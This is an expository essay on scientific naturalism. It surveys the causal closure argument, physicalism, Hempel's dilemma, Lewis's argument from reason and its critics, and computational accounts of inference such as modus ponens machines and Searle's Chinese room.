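# Scientific naturalism, reason, meaning and normativity, and the debate over scientism

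## What naturalism claims and what it is asked to explain

Scientific naturalism is a family of views on which the natural world is all there is, or on which science has authority over every kind of inquiry. The current use of the word comes from American philosophers of the first half of the twentieth century, such as John Dewey, Ernest Nagel and Roy Wood Sellars, who wanted philosophy and science to work closely together. They held that nothing supernatural exists and that scientific method should be used to investigate everything, including the "human spirit". David Papineau points out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Naturalism* (2007) that most philosophers today would accept roughly that much, so the label does little to distinguish their views. Their disagreements begin with how human thought fits into the natural world.

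A woman looks out of her window, sees that the street is wet, infers that it rained in the night, and picks up an umbrella on her way out. One can ask what caused her belief. Light from the street reached her eyes, signals travelled along her optic nerves, and something happened in her brain that depended on what she had learned about streets and weather.

One can also ask what makes her belief a belief about rain. The shower is over, and there may never have been one, since a passing cleaning truck could have left the water. Her belief is still about rain, and it is false if the water came from the truck. Philosophers call this property of being about something intentionality. The content of a thought or sentence is what it represents as being so, and the thought or sentence is true if things are that way and false if they are not.

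One can also ask what makes the inference good. Wet streets are decent evidence of rain. But if she knew that the truck comes at six every morning, it would be a poor inference, even after a night when it did rain. Calling an inference good or poor implies something about what she ought, or has reason, to think. Philosophers call such claims normative. A naturalist needs to give some account of all this, even if the account is that there is less to explain than people suppose.

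### Two claims under one name

Ontological naturalism is the claim that everything that exists belongs to the natural world the sciences study. Methodological naturalism is the claim that philosophy and other inquiry should be constrained by the methods and results of science. (Philosophers of religion also use "methodological naturalism" for the different idea that scientists can do their work without taking a stand on religion.) Physicalism is a narrower ontological claim that everything in space and time is physical or consists wholly of the physical. Critics call some of the stronger versions of naturalism "scientism", though the meaning of that word is disputed.

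In *On the Prospects for Naturalism*, Tebben explains why people hold the two claims together, using a strict version of the methodological claim on which only scientific explanations are legitimate. The reasoning is that we believe in things because they explain something, so if only scientific explanations count, we have grounds to believe only in what science needs.

But that thought is about what we have grounds to believe, while the ontological claim is about what exists. Tebben quotes the philosopher Barry Stroud, who says that physicists study only the physical aspects of the world, so if there is more to the world, physics doesn't cover it. Adding "And there is nothing else" takes a further, metaphysical step.

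Some philosophers accept a naturalist picture of what exists but reach it by a method that looks quite unlike science. The best-known example is the "Canberra Plan", inspired by David Lewis and led by Frank Jackson and David Chalmers. Its followers first analyse an everyday concept from the armchair. They might define belief, for example, as the state that perceptions typically cause and that combines with desires to produce action. They then look to science for something, perhaps a physical state, that fits the description. Papineau doubts that the armchair stage is as independent of empirical claims as it looks. The definition of "belief" gives philosophers something to investigate only if they also assume that people really have inner states of this kind, and that assumption is a factual claim that could turn out false. If Papineau is right, the Canberra planners are better methodological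 naturalists than they admit. Still, one can plainly be a physicalist and believe in armchair analysis.

The reverse combination also has defenders. Hilary Putnam argued that our best-supported scientific theories commit us to numbers, so we should believe in them. He defers to science throughout, yet concludes that there are objects that have no place in space or time and cause nothing. The linguist Noam Chomsky declines to enter the ontological debate. As Daniel Stoljar explains in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Physicalism* (2001), Chomsky thinks the methods of science are our best hope of understanding consciousness, and sees no clear further project in arguing over whether everything is physical. That project is either ordinary science under a misleading name or an attempt to find out about the world by some other route, which a methodological naturalist should not make.

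### The argument from causal closure

Papineau uses the history of physics to answer critics who sometimes treat physicalism as a commitment people adopt without argument. In the early seventeenth century the mechanical philosophers held that bodies act on one another only by impact, and Leibniz saw that this left Descartes' immaterial mind unable to move anything. Newton's physics made room again for the mind to affect matter, because it allowed forces that act without contact and put no limit on how many kinds there were. Early Newtonians could therefore list mental and vital forces alongside magnetism and gravity.

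In the middle of the nineteenth century, physicists came to accept the conservation of energy, which further limited what a mental force could be. A special mental force could still exist, but it had to follow strict laws, because a force that arose spontaneously might add energy to the world. In the twentieth century, physiologists studied nerve cells in detail and found no effects that required more than the basic forces that act outside living bodies. By mid-century only a minority still believed in special mental or vital forces, and in the 1950s philosophers began to publish arguments for physicalism.

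This history led to the thesis of causal closure, the thesis that every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause or has its chance fixed by physical causes. The clause about chance accommodates quantum mechanics. Even if an atom's decay is a matter of chance, earlier physical conditions determine how likely it is, and a separate mental cause would have to change that probability to have any effect.

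The argument for physicalism about the mind then runs as follows.

1. Mental causes have physical effects. The woman's belief that it rained makes her hand close on the umbrella.
2. Those effects have sufficient physical causes. Her hand closes because muscles contract, the muscles contract because nerves fire, and so on back.
3. There is no systematic double causation. Movements like hers do not regularly have two independent causes, each of them enough by itself.

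So her belief is not something separate from the physical causes of her movement.

The argument is more or less valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to give up a premise. Few now reject the second premise. The evidence for it is mostly that people have looked hard in the right place and found nothing to contradict it, which is good evidence but not proof (Papineau himself says only that the physiology "arguably" supports the tighter limit). Some critics accept the premise and use it against the naturalist, arguing that if nerve firings are enough to cause what she does, her reasons have no effect.

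Denying the first premise gives epiphenomenalism, the view that physical events cause mental events but mental events cause nothing physical. On that view, her belief about the rain does not help cause her to say "it rained", so it is puzzling how her saying so could be evidence that she believes it. Stoljar thinks this objection is weaker than it looks, because evidence for something does not always have to be caused by it.

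The third premise has exceptions. When two soldiers in a firing squad each fire a fatal shot, the death has two sufficient causes. But it is hard to believe that every deliberate movement has two sufficient causes in this way. Papineau objects that both escapes require causal arrangements found nowhere else in nature. This seems right, but it is a judgement about which theory is simpler, and a philosopher with a strong independent argument that consciousness is not physical may accept the less simple theory.

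The argument also applies only to things that have physical effects. Her belief has them, but it is much less clear whether the *goodness* of her inference does, and numbers presumably have none. Papineau raises a second challenge for such cases. Whatever we know about the world reaches us through sense organs and brains, so it is hard to see how anyone could know a fact that makes no difference to anything physical. He makes the point about moral facts and extends it to the norms of reasoning. This challenge is about knowledge, though, and someone might meet it without showing that norms are physical.

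### Reduction and supervenience

"Not something separate" can mean several things. In the strictest sense, it means that the mental property is a physical property, as heat is molecular motion. That would be a reduction, which shows that facts of one kind are nothing over and above facts of another kind.

The standard objection is that different physical states could do the same mental job. Two people can both think about the square root of two without their brains sharing any interesting physical property, and an alien or an android might manage it with no neurons. The same goes for believing that it rained. So many physicalists call themselves non-reductive. They hold that some physical state underlies each case of the belief, though not the same kind of state every time. (They are rejecting an identity between kinds. Most would still say that her having the belief is nothing over and above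 the physical facts.)

Philosophers describe the dependence that remains as supervenience. One kind of property supervenes on another when there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. Lewis's example is a picture printed as a grid of dots. The picture may be symmetrical or cluttered, but no two pictures can differ in those respects unless they differ somewhere in their dots. Likewise, if physicalism is true, a complete physical duplicate of our world would contain a duplicate of the woman, and she too would believe that it rained.

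Supervenience is too weak to define physicalism. Wherever Socrates exists, so does the set whose only member is Socrates, but a set is a very different kind of thing from a man. A dualist could likewise say that the physical facts guarantee the mental facts but are distinct from them. Stoljar reports that most philosophers now accept this and look for a stronger condition, for instance that physical properties play the causal role that defines a mental property, or that the mental facts hold in virtue of the physical ones.

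Jaegwon Kim objected that non-reductive physicalism seems to give actions two causes. Suppose a woman's belief leads her to take an umbrella. If the belief is a different property from the brain state that underlies it, both seem to cause her hand to move. The usual reply is that double causes are objectionable only when they are independent, and these are not, since the brain state is enough for the belief. Another reply is that the belief made the difference, because she would still have taken the umbrella if a slightly different brain state had underlain the same belief, but not without the belief. This reply is attractive, but it makes the causal closure of the physical harder to defend, because the movement now seems to have a mental cause instead of a physical one. Papineau suggests restating closure so that it says only that earlier physical conditions determine every physical effect,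 or its chance, by law, whatever we choose to call the cause.

None of this explains what makes her belief a belief about rain, or what makes her inference a good one. Supervenience guarantees that a physical duplicate would match her in both respects, but it doesn't explain why. A reduction would have to identify the facts responsible. For good inference, the most popular candidate is reliability: a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. Tebben objects that this changes the subject, because to call a belief unjustified is partly to say that one may not hold it, and no such prohibition follows from the fact that a process often goes wrong. A naturalist can answer that the prohibition is only a way of talking about reliability, or that some further natural fact accounts for it.

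### What counts as physical

All of these formulations use the word "physical", which is hard to define. This difficulty is called Hempel's dilemma, after the philosopher of science Carl Hempel. If "physical" means whatever present physics describes, physicalism is probably false, because present physics is incomplete and will change. If it means whatever some future, finished physics will describe, physicalism is empty, because nobody knows what that physics will contain, and it might even include minds. Firt, Hemmo and Shenker (2022) note in *Hempel's Dilemma* that Hempel's own passage mentions only past and present physics, and that Tim Crane and Hugh Mellor added the half about future physics in 1990.

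One answer is that present physics is good enough for the purpose. Bokulich (2011), in *Hempel's Dilemma and domains of physics*, argues that mental processes fall well within the conditions where current theories work, so future discoveries in physics will not bear on the mind. This suits the closure argument, which rested on what physiologists found in nerve cells, not on a theory of everything. But it supports physicalism only about minds and does not define the physical in general. Stoljar adds that defining the physical by true theories would be wrong anyway. Medieval physicists explained the flight of a thrown stone by a property they called impetus. Nothing has impetus, but it would be a physical property if something did.

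Another answer defines the physical negatively, as the non-mental. This fails because the vital force that biologists once believed in would be neither mental nor physical, and pain would be both if it really is a certain kind of nerve firing. A repaired version requires only that nothing *fundamental* be mental. This at least makes clear what physicalists about the mind deny, and it excludes minds from the finished physics by stipulation. Stoljar objects that it also rules out by definition a world whose basic properties are both mental and physical, which seems far-fetched but possible.

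Alyssa Ney is one of a few philosophers who do not treat physicalism as a thesis. She takes it to be an attitude, a resolve to believe in only the things that exist according to physics. But future physicists might have to add irreducible minds to their theories. Someone with Ney's attitude would then believe in such minds, and we should no longer call that person a physicalist.

Firt and his co-authors argue that the dilemma applies to any theory that explains what we observe by a hidden structure and that may change as inquiry goes on, including dualist theories of mind. They do not try to solve it. If they are right, the dilemma gives nobody a reason to prefer dualism, but physicalists still lack a definition. Perhaps physicalists can do without one, since people use many concepts they cannot define. Tebben's formulation of ontological naturalism is similarly imprecise: what exists is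 what plays a role in our best sciences or in successors "very similar" to them. How similar they must be is a matter of judgement, but that vagueness does not make the claim empty.

### How many philosophers accept it

In *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey*, Bourget and Chalmers asked professional philosophers for their views on 100 questions. They invited 7,685 people, mostly regular faculty in English-speaking countries and philosophers elsewhere who publish in English. Of those invited, 1,785 (23%) completed the survey.

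| Question | Accept or lean toward | Accept or lean toward the opposite | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naturalism about philosophy | 50.2% | 31.1% | 19.1% |
| Physicalism about the mind | 51.9% | 32.1% | 15.9% |

These percentages leave out people who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough. Counting them and correcting for gender and specialism lowers support for naturalism to 42% and for physicalism to about 49%. The two answers are strongly but far from perfectly correlated (0.62), as one would expect if they are separate claims.

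The survey is decent evidence that neither view is fringe or a consensus in this population. It is weaker evidence about philosophers in general, because the sample leans heavily toward the analytic, English-language tradition and more than three quarters of those invited did not complete the survey. It is also unclear what the respondents were agreeing to, because philosophers use the word "naturalism" in such different ways.

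Counting philosophers' opinions would help show whether naturalism is true only if philosophers tended to converge on the truth, and Bourget and Chalmers decline to assume that they do. Stoljar also worries that, in our "overwhelmingly physicalist" intellectual culture, people accept weaker arguments for physicalism than they would accept against it. "Overwhelmingly" is too strong for philosophy departments, since a third of respondents take the other side, but his worry about standards of argument would apply even if physicalists were a bare majority.

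## The case that reasoning cannot be a wholly natural process

If nerve firings are enough to make a woman pick up her umbrella, it is not obvious what role her reasons for thinking that it rained play in her action. The argument from reason uses this puzzle against naturalism. Naturalists think they hold their view because the evidence supports it. But if naturalism implies that nobody believes anything because the evidence supports it, they are wrong about why they are naturalists.

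Taliaferro (2025), in *The Argument from Reason Revisited*, finds an early version of this argument in Plato's *Phaedo*. Socrates, in prison on the day of his execution, complains that one could describe how his bones and sinews keep him sitting there and still leave out the real cause, which is that he judged it right to stay. The modern debate began with C. S. Lewis, a literary scholar better known for his children's books and his defences of Christianity.

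### Lewis's first version and Anscombe's reply

In *Miracles*, Lewis (1947) compared two men who think that a dog is dangerous. One has often seen it muzzled and has noticed that messengers avoid the house. The other was bitten by a black dog in childhood and has feared black dogs ever since. Learning why the first man holds his belief makes us take it more seriously, while learning why the second man does makes us dismiss it. Lewis drew a general rule from this: no thought is valid if irrational causes fully explain it. He argued that since we apply the rule to a man with delirium tremens who reports snakes in the house, we should also apply it to human thought as a whole. According to naturalism, Lewis said, all our thoughts come from a system that is not rational. By his rule they are then all worthless, including the thought that naturalism is true.

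He found the same idea in the biologist J. B. S. Haldane, who had written that if the motions of atoms in his brain wholly determined his thinking, he would have no reason to suppose his beliefs true, and hence no reason to suppose that his brain was made of atoms. (Haldane later withdrew the argument, in a 1954 article called "I Repent an Error".)

Elizabeth Anscombe replied at Oxford's Socratic Club in February 1948. She was in her twenties, a student of Ludwig Wittgenstein and a Catholic. She thought this was a bad way to refute naturalism, though she too saw no good reason to accept it. Her paper is the last item in Anscombe (1981), *Metaphysics and the Philosophy of Mind*.

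She objected first to the word "irrational". Wishful thinking and party loyalty are irrational causes of belief. Brain tumours and delirium tremens are not irrational in that sense, and we discount the opinions that come with them only because we have learned that such conditions tend to go with unreasonable opinions. So we can't infer anything about a belief's merits from its having a non-rational cause until we know what beliefs with that sort of cause are usually like.

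She also asked what Lewis meant by "valid". We explain the word by going through good and bad arguments and showing where the bad ones fail. We can still do this if naturalism is true. The validity of a written argument does not depend on what caused someone to write it.

Anscombe saw that Lewis could reply that a valid argument on paper is not enough, since the person must also have reached the conclusion *by* that argument. If physical causes already account for the belief, there seems to be no room for reasoning to explain it. She answered that Lewis wrongly assumed a belief can have only one explanation. When we ask why someone believes something, we may be asking for causes or for the person's reasons. A scientist looking for causes looks for regularities, but a man giving his reasons is not reporting a regularity he has observed in himself. If his reasons are good and are genuinely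 his, then "his thought is rational, whatever causal statements we make about him".

The point about irrational causes seems plainly right, and Lewis conceded it. The last reply is less secure because it depends heavily on what makes a reason "genuinely his".

### The revised argument

Lewis rewrote most of the chapter for a paperback edition in 1960. Smilde (2011), in *What Lewis really did to Miracles*, counts ten paragraphs removed and twenty-five added, and finds that the word "irrational" disappeared from the chapter. In the new version, "The Cardinal Difficulty of Naturalism", Lewis begins his case by distinguishing two senses of "because". When we say Grandfather is ill because he ate lobster, we give the cause of his illness, a relation Lewis called cause and effect. When we say Grandfather must be ill because he hasn't got up yet, we give evidence that he is ill, a relation Lewis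 called ground and consequent.

A belief worth holding needs both causes and grounds. It has causes because it is an event, and without grounds it is a poor guide to the truth. But it is unclear how the two are related. If the causes were sufficient, the belief would have arisen whether or not there were any grounds for it.

Lewis argued that one thought can cause another by being *seen* to be a ground for it. Simply being a ground isn't enough, because nobody draws all the conclusions that follow from what they believe. Seeing that one thought is a ground for another is an act of knowing, he held, and must depend only on the thing known. If a bad cold fully explains the ringing in my ears, I am not hearing anything. In the same way, if something other than the truth fully explains my thought, I don't know anything by it. Lewis concluded that naturalists leave no place for knowing, because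 they explain every thought by earlier events in nature.

The comparison with hearing does not quite support him. Real hearing also has a full physical explanation, one that begins with a noise. The ringing doesn't count as hearing because its explanation includes no outside sound. A naturalist can therefore accept the example and conclude that knowledge needs the right kind of physical cause. However, this answer works better for sounds than for logic, because a noise can start a causal chain, whereas the fact that one statement implies another has no location and doesn't happen at any time.

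Looking back in 1981, Anscombe still thought her criticisms just, but she found in them no recognition of how deep the problem was. She called Lewis's revision "much less slick" than the original and a more serious investigation. She also thought he had failed to examine the notion of an act of knowing that depends solely on what is known, which was the crucial one, and that he still relied on an unexamined idea of "full explanation". But she allowed that nobody had yet answered his question about what grounds have to do with the actual occurrence of a belief. This is a considerable concession from someone who had once treated the question as mostly a muddle about the word "because". (According to Smilde, each of them is on record as saying "I won".)

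### The argument in steps

One can now state the argument without the mistakes of 1947.

1. People hold some beliefs because of their grounds. They accept a conclusion because they see that other things they believe support it.
2. If naturalism is true, every belief has a sufficient physical cause, which a scientist could describe without mentioning grounds.
3. If a belief has a sufficient physical cause of that sort, nobody holds it because of its grounds.
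4. So if naturalism is true, nobody holds any belief because of its grounds.
5. So naturalism is false.

The argument is valid. Premise 1 is hard to argue against, since anyone who does so offers grounds and hopes they will have some effect. Still, a thorough sceptic might not accept it, as Richard Carrier notes in Internet Infidels' *Critical Review of Victor Reppert's Defense of the Argument from Reason* (2004). Without premise 1, the argument shows at most that nobody believes naturalism for good reasons, and naturalism might still be true. Koons draws the same distinction in *Epistemological Objections to Materialism*, saying that a view that is self-defeating in this way is either false or unknowable.

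Premise 2 is causal closure applied to beliefs. Physicalists accept it, though somebody who calls herself a naturalist in a looser sense might not.

That leaves the exclusion premise, the claim that a sufficient physical cause prevents anyone from holding a belief because of its grounds. Nearly all the serious disagreement is about this premise. Examples like the man bitten by a black dog do little to support it. As Carrier says, what makes a belief dubious is that the process behind it is bad at finding the truth, and we can't tell whether a process is bad at that just from knowing that it is causal.

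### Reasons as causes

Anscombe replied in 1948 that giving one's reasons is not naming a cause. If she is right, reasons and physical causes cannot compete, and the exclusion premise fails. But Victor Reppert, the American philosopher who revived Lewis's argument, observes on his blog, Dangerous Idea (2021), that her reply seems to rest on a doctrine common among Wittgenstein's followers, that reasons are not causes.

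Donald Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) persuaded many philosophers to drop that doctrine. He pointed out that a person can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not *for* that reason. The same holds for beliefs. Suppose a juror follows a sound argument that the defendant is innocent, but believes it only because he looks like her brother. She has good grounds and knows what they are, yet they are not why she believes he is innocent. It is natural to say that the resemblance, not the argument, caused her belief. Anscombe could say that the juror would give her real reason if she examined herself honestly. But presumably her answer would be right only if it picked out what actually moved her.

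So far this helps Lewis, because it means naturalists can't treat reasons and causes as separate. But Davidson also thought that each particular mental event is a physical event, although no strict laws connect mental kinds with physical kinds. On this view, the woman's noticing that the street is wet is an event in her brain. When that brain event leads her to conclude that it rained, so does her reason, because they are the same event. If Davidson is right, the exclusion premise is false.

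Davidson admitted that causation alone is not enough. In his best-known example, a climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would do it. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His reasons caused the movement, but he did not let go for those reasons. Reasons have to cause things in the right way, and Davidson doubted that anyone could spell out what that way is. Lewis's phrase "being seen to be a ground" names the right way in the case of inference but doesn't explain it.

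Another worry about Davidson's view is that an event can cause something without all of its features mattering. In Fred Dretske's example, a soprano's high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if she had been singing nonsense. Perhaps the brain event that is the woman's reason likewise has its effects only because of its electrical properties, and its being about a wet street makes no difference.

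### The exclusion problem

Jaegwon Kim's objection about double causes, which he developed most fully in *Mind in a Physical World* (1998), turns this worry into a general argument that applies to inferences as well as actions. The brain state that underlies the woman's belief that the street is wet, together with the rest of her brain, is enough to produce the one that underlies her belief that it rained. The content of her first belief therefore plays no part in causing the second, unless having that content is nothing more than being in a certain physical state.

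Kim took the problem as a reason to reduce mental states to physical ones, not to reject physicalism. If believing that the street is wet is just being in a state with certain typical causes and effects, and a particular brain state fills that role in her, then the belief has whatever causal powers the brain state has. The problem is therefore worst for naturalists who accept closure but say that beliefs are something more than the physical states that underlie them. A reductionist avoids it, provided that content can be reduced, which is a substantial assumption.

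Two defenders of Lewis, Brandon Rickabaugh and Todd Buras, used similar reasoning in 2017 to support the exclusion premise. According to Miklós Szalai's *Causes and Reasons* (Internet Infidels, 2024), they argue that because different brain states can underlie the same thought, the cause must be whatever is peculiar to the brain state on that occasion, not the content that all the versions share. If so, they argue, the brain would have produced the conclusion in just the same way had the premises been different or absent.

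This last step looks wrong. If what a person thinks depends on the state of her brain, then she could not have had different premises without being in a different brain state. Had the woman believed that the street was dry, her brain would have been in a different state, which would probably have led her to a different conclusion. Szalai makes the related point that the complete physical explanation of how someone reaches a conclusion from one set of premises differs from the explanation of how she reaches it from another set, or from none.

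The most popular reply to Kim goes further and denies that the physical state is always the better candidate for the cause. Stephen Yablo, in "Mental Causation" (1992), imagined a pigeon trained to peck at anything red, which pecks when shown a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but scarlet is more specific than the pecking required, since the pigeon would have pecked at crimson too. Yablo held that a cause should be proportional to its effect, meaning that it should include what the effect needed and leave out what made no difference. On this view, the pigeon pecked because the triangle was red. Likewise, the woman's belief is the proportional cause of her conclusion, because the exact pattern of firing in her brain includes more detail than the conclusion required.

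Some philosophers doubt that proportionality is a condition on causes, as opposed to a mark of useful explanations. It would be odd to deny that the triangle's scarlet colour helped make the pigeon peck, but the naturalist doesn't need to deny it. The reply seems to show that the belief also makes a difference, and that its doing so alongside the physical cause is not a coincidence, which is enough to resist the exclusion premise.

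However, it gives a causal role to the woman's *believing* that the street is wet, whereas Lewis was asking about the fact that a wet street is evidence of rain. The man who fears black dogs also has a belief, that this dog is black, and it may well be the proportional cause of his thinking the dog dangerous, but it is a poor ground for thinking so. To separate the two cases, the naturalist has to add that the woman responds to evidential support as such. She draws conclusions when her beliefs support them, and she would drop this one if she heard about the street-cleaning truck. It is still disputed whether having these dispositions amounts to *seeing* that the evidence is good or is only a very reliable imitation of it. Lewis thought that responses could improve indefinitely without ever becoming insight. He gave examples of responses that are not insight, such as expecting fire whenever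 one sees smoke, but he did not show that more complicated responses couldn't be.

### Reppert and his critics

Reppert's book *C. S. Lewis's Dangerous Idea* (2003) divides the argument into six arguments. Four concern intentionality, truth, the laws of logic and the reliability of our faculties. In another, Reppert restates Lewis's question about how the content of a premise can cause anyone to accept a conclusion. The remaining one concerns the unity of the thinker. If one person believes that all men are mortal and another believes that Socrates is a man, neither can yet infer that Socrates is mortal. A single thinker has to hold both thoughts, and Reppert doubts that a brain made of separate parts can do that.

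Szalai replies that the digestive system also uses many parts to perform a single task. This comparison is weak, because digestion doesn't require any one thing to be aware of all the parts of the meal at once. A better answer would be that the parts of a brain affect one another in ways that two people's brains do not, so we can learn little from the two-person case about what one brain can do.

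Reppert's general claim is that a physical explanation, at the most basic level, mentions no purpose, aboutness, norms or first-person point of view. *The Problem with Metaphysical Naturalism (According to Victor Reppert)*, a post at The Secular Frontier by a naturalist who has argued with him for thirty-five years, accepts this but denies that it causes any trouble. Suppose Sam reads a newspaper column attacking a budget proposal and finds it convincing. One can explain his new belief by the column's arguments, or by the light that reached his eyes and the brain states that followed. Considered as abstract propositions, the arguments can no more cause his belief than a prime number can. But *considering* an argument is something he does with his brain, and brain activity can cause things, so the post concludes that reasoning has causal power even though reasons do not.

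In a recent defence of the argument from reason, Taliaferro responds to an objection Peter van Inwagen made in 2024, that principles of reasoning are abstract objects and abstract objects do not influence anything. Taliaferro grants this but answers that his *grasp* of a principle does have an influence. Asked for the smallest number that equals the sum of its smaller divisors, he says "six" because he grasps that one, two and three are its divisors and add up to it. He says a causal account of his answer that leaves this out is as incomplete as *Hamlet* without the Prince.

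Both sides agree that grasping a reason causes belief, but they disagree about whether the brain does the grasping. Taliaferro thinks it can't, because one could observe everything in a person's brain without finding out what she thinks or feels. Naturalists usually reply that people knew about water for centuries without knowing that it was H2O. Taliaferro answers that examining water's composition reveals that it is H2O, whereas examining a brain never reveals thinking. This may be a good argument, but it is no longer an argument from *reason*, since it applies equally well to a toothache. In 1947 Lewis had explicitly said that his own argument left open whether pains and mental images belong to nature.

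Carrier's main complaint is that Reppert slides from "naturalists have not explained rational inference" to "naturalists cannot explain it". Carrier is right that the exclusion premise requires the stronger claim, and nobody has proved it. Reppert could more modestly take for granted that people reason and ask which view of the world explains it best, an approach Smilde also finds in Lewis's revision. But the same questions then apply to the rival explanations. How the fact that one statement implies another could affect what happens in a soul seems about as puzzling as how it could affect what happens in a brain.

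Szalai's attempt at a positive account is less successful. He imagines an airport where one set of lights flashes for each plane from the north and another for each plane from the south. A mirror reflects both. Somebody looking at the mirror can see that twelve planes came from the north and thirteen from the south, twenty-five in all, and Szalai suggests that one part of the brain might draw conclusions from others in this way. But the person looking at the mirror does the addition, not the mirror. Naturalists who appeal to computers have a stronger argument, because a computer does perform the addition.

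### Nagel's version

Thomas Nagel, an atheist, makes a case of this kind without appealing to religion. In *The Last Word* (1997) he argues that we cannot assess our own reasoning without relying on it. Suppose someone says that we find an inference compelling only because evolution built us that way. She presumably thinks the evidence supports this claim, and in thinking so she relies on inferences that she takes to be correct, not just compelling. Evolution may well help explain how we came to reason, but Nagel says he can accept such an explanation only if it is compatible with his following the rules of logic because they are correct.

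Taken by itself, this is weaker than Lewis's argument, because it gives a condition that a naturalist account must meet but doesn't show that no such account can meet it. It also differs from Alvin Plantinga's argument, which is about how likely unguided evolution is to produce reliable beliefs. Nagel went further in *Mind and Cosmos* (2012), where he says he thinks standard materialism can explain neither what reason is, given what the world is made of, nor how it came to exist. In his view, a good theory should show that the appearance of beings who can discover objective truths was not a fluke. He rejects the idea that God intended it, because this puts the explanation outside the natural order. He suggests instead that nature might contain teleological laws, which make some outcomes more likely because of what they lead to, but he doesn't say what any such law would be.

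Reviewers were mostly hostile. Brian Leiter and Michael Weisberg, in *The Nation*, said that Nagel was attacking the view that every science reduces to physics, which few philosophers or biologists now hold. That is fair, but a naturalist who gives up reduction still has to answer Kim. Elliott Sober objected in the *Boston Review* that a remarkable event need not have been likely. Each step in a long history can make sense given the one before, even if the outcome was improbable at the start. This seems right, and it removes much of the motive for teleological laws, though it has no bearing on what reasoning consists in. H. Allen Orr, a biologist, pointed out in the *New York Review of Books* that if nature has goals, consciousness does not appear to be a high priority, since many lineages lack it or have become simpler over time.

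### Theism, dualism or purpose in nature

These philosophers agree that naturalism leaves something out, but they disagree widely about what to add. Koons sorts the options by which part of materialism each rejects. Dualists who think immaterial minds act on bodies deny that physical causes are always enough, as do theists who think God intervenes. Strong emergentists deny that all explanation runs from the smallest parts upwards. They think that matter organised in the right way gains new powers that its parts do not account for. Idealists deny that the material world is independent of minds.

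William Hasker, another defender of the argument, combines two of these. He thinks the brain gives rise to a mind that is a distinct thing with its own powers. Taliaferro also believes that persons are more than their bodies, but he says his argument counts only against "scientific" naturalism, and that a naturalism on which reasoning persons emerge and do not reduce to anything non-mental might survive it. Nagel's purposive laws would still be laws of nature, though they would make nature stranger than most scientists suppose. So even if the exclusion premise is true, we can't infer from it which of these views to adopt.

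Lewis needed another premise to reach God. In *Miracles* he argued that reason can depend on other reason but never on something that lacks it. He concluded that human reason, which is not self-sufficient because it develops after birth and stops every night, must come from a reason that has always existed. But this is a claim about where the capacity to reason comes from, while the exclusion premise is about what causes a belief on a particular occasion. One could accept that a woman who infers that it rained must be responding to her evidence, and that no physical cause can do this for her, and still think that she acquired the ability from things that lacked it. She was once an embryo, and embryos don't infer anything. Lewis could answer that the embryo had reasoning parents, or that God is at work in its development, but the first answer doesn't explain how the earliest reasoners acquired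 the ability, and the second assumes what he set out to prove.

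## The case that thinking and knowing can be explained by science

Lewis thought that reason could never come from things that lack it. Naturalists who reject this have to explain how it could, and many of them begin with machines that do logic. They also have to explain what makes some beliefs better founded than others, and they disagree a good deal about this.

### A machine that follows a rule of logic

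In 1879 the German logician Gottlob Frege published a notation in which one can check every step of a proof by looking only at the shapes of the symbols. A machine can do that kind of checking. Take modus ponens, the rule that leads from "P" and "if P then Q" to "Q". Imagine a machine with a tray of cards, one of which reads W and another W→R. It works like this:

1. It searches the tray for a card with an arrow and finds W→R.
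2. It compares the marks to the left of the arrow with the marks on each of the other cards until it finds a match.
3. It copies the marks to the right of the arrow onto a blank card and drops that card into the tray.

The tray now contains a card that reads R. We can read W as "the street is wet", R as "it rained" and the arrow as "if … then". Logicians usually count "if W then R" as false only when W is true and R is false. So if both original cards are true, the new one must be true too. This holds for any sentences we substitute for the letters, so a machine that starts with only true cards will never print a false one.

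Suppose someone wires the machine backwards, so that it matches the marks to the right of the arrow and copies the marks to the left. Given "if the truck came, the street is wet" and "the street is wet", it will print "the truck came", which may be false because rain could have wet the street. Both machines obey the laws of physics, but the miswired one's steps don't preserve truth.

This helps the naturalist resist the exclusion premise, on which physical causes leave grounds with nothing to do. Closing switches are enough to make the first machine print R. But the machine also prints R because the other cards imply it, in the sense that the switches respond to exactly the pattern that guarantees truth. Had the first card been different, no new card would have appeared. Here the physical explanation and the logical one don't compete. (A defender of Lewis will say that the machine borrows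 its logic from whoever wired it. The naturalist then has to argue that evolution and learning can do the wiring.)

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that a single simple machine could follow any exact set of rules for handling symbols. From the 1970s the American philosopher Jerry Fodor developed this idea into a theory of the mind. He held that beliefs are sentences in an inner code and that thinking consists of operations on the shapes of those sentences.

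Most reasoning isn't like modus ponens, though. Wet streets make rain likely but don't imply it. Machines can calculate probabilities too, but someone has to decide which hypotheses are worth considering and how plausible they were to start with. Fodor came to doubt that his theory could explain this. In *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000), he pointed out that how simple or plausible a hypothesis is depends on everything else one believes, and one can't determine that from the form of a single sentence. This is a serious gap in the theory, but it doesn't show that no mechanism could reason this way.

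The more basic objection is that the cards mean something only to the people who use them. If we decide that W stands for "the tank is full" and R for "the valve is open", nothing in the machine changes. Even the logical operation a machine performs can depend on how we interpret it. A circuit that gives a high voltage only when both of its inputs are high computes "and" if high voltage stands for "true", but "or" if high voltage stands for "false".

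John Searle made the objection famous in 1980 with a thought experiment about a man who knows no Chinese but answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook for matching characters. To people outside the room his answers look like a native speaker's, yet he understands none of it. Some of Searle's critics reply that the whole system understands Chinese, even though the man does not. Others say that symbols get their content from their connection to things in the world, which the man's symbols lack. On this view, a robot with cameras and limbs would have that connection, as we do through our senses. Whether any such connection is enough is a separate problem. Until it is solved, we can use the machine to explain how thoughts could follow one another in a sensible order, but not how there come to be thoughts.

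### Quine's proposal

Even if brains compute and their symbols mean something, one can still ask which beliefs a person is justified in holding. Philosophers long regarded this as a question for philosophy alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism in Epistemology* lists two assumptions behind that attitude. One is that careful reflection, rather than empirical research, is the way to find out what knowledge and justification are. The other is that epistemology, the theory of knowledge, is independent of the sciences in both its methods and subject matter.

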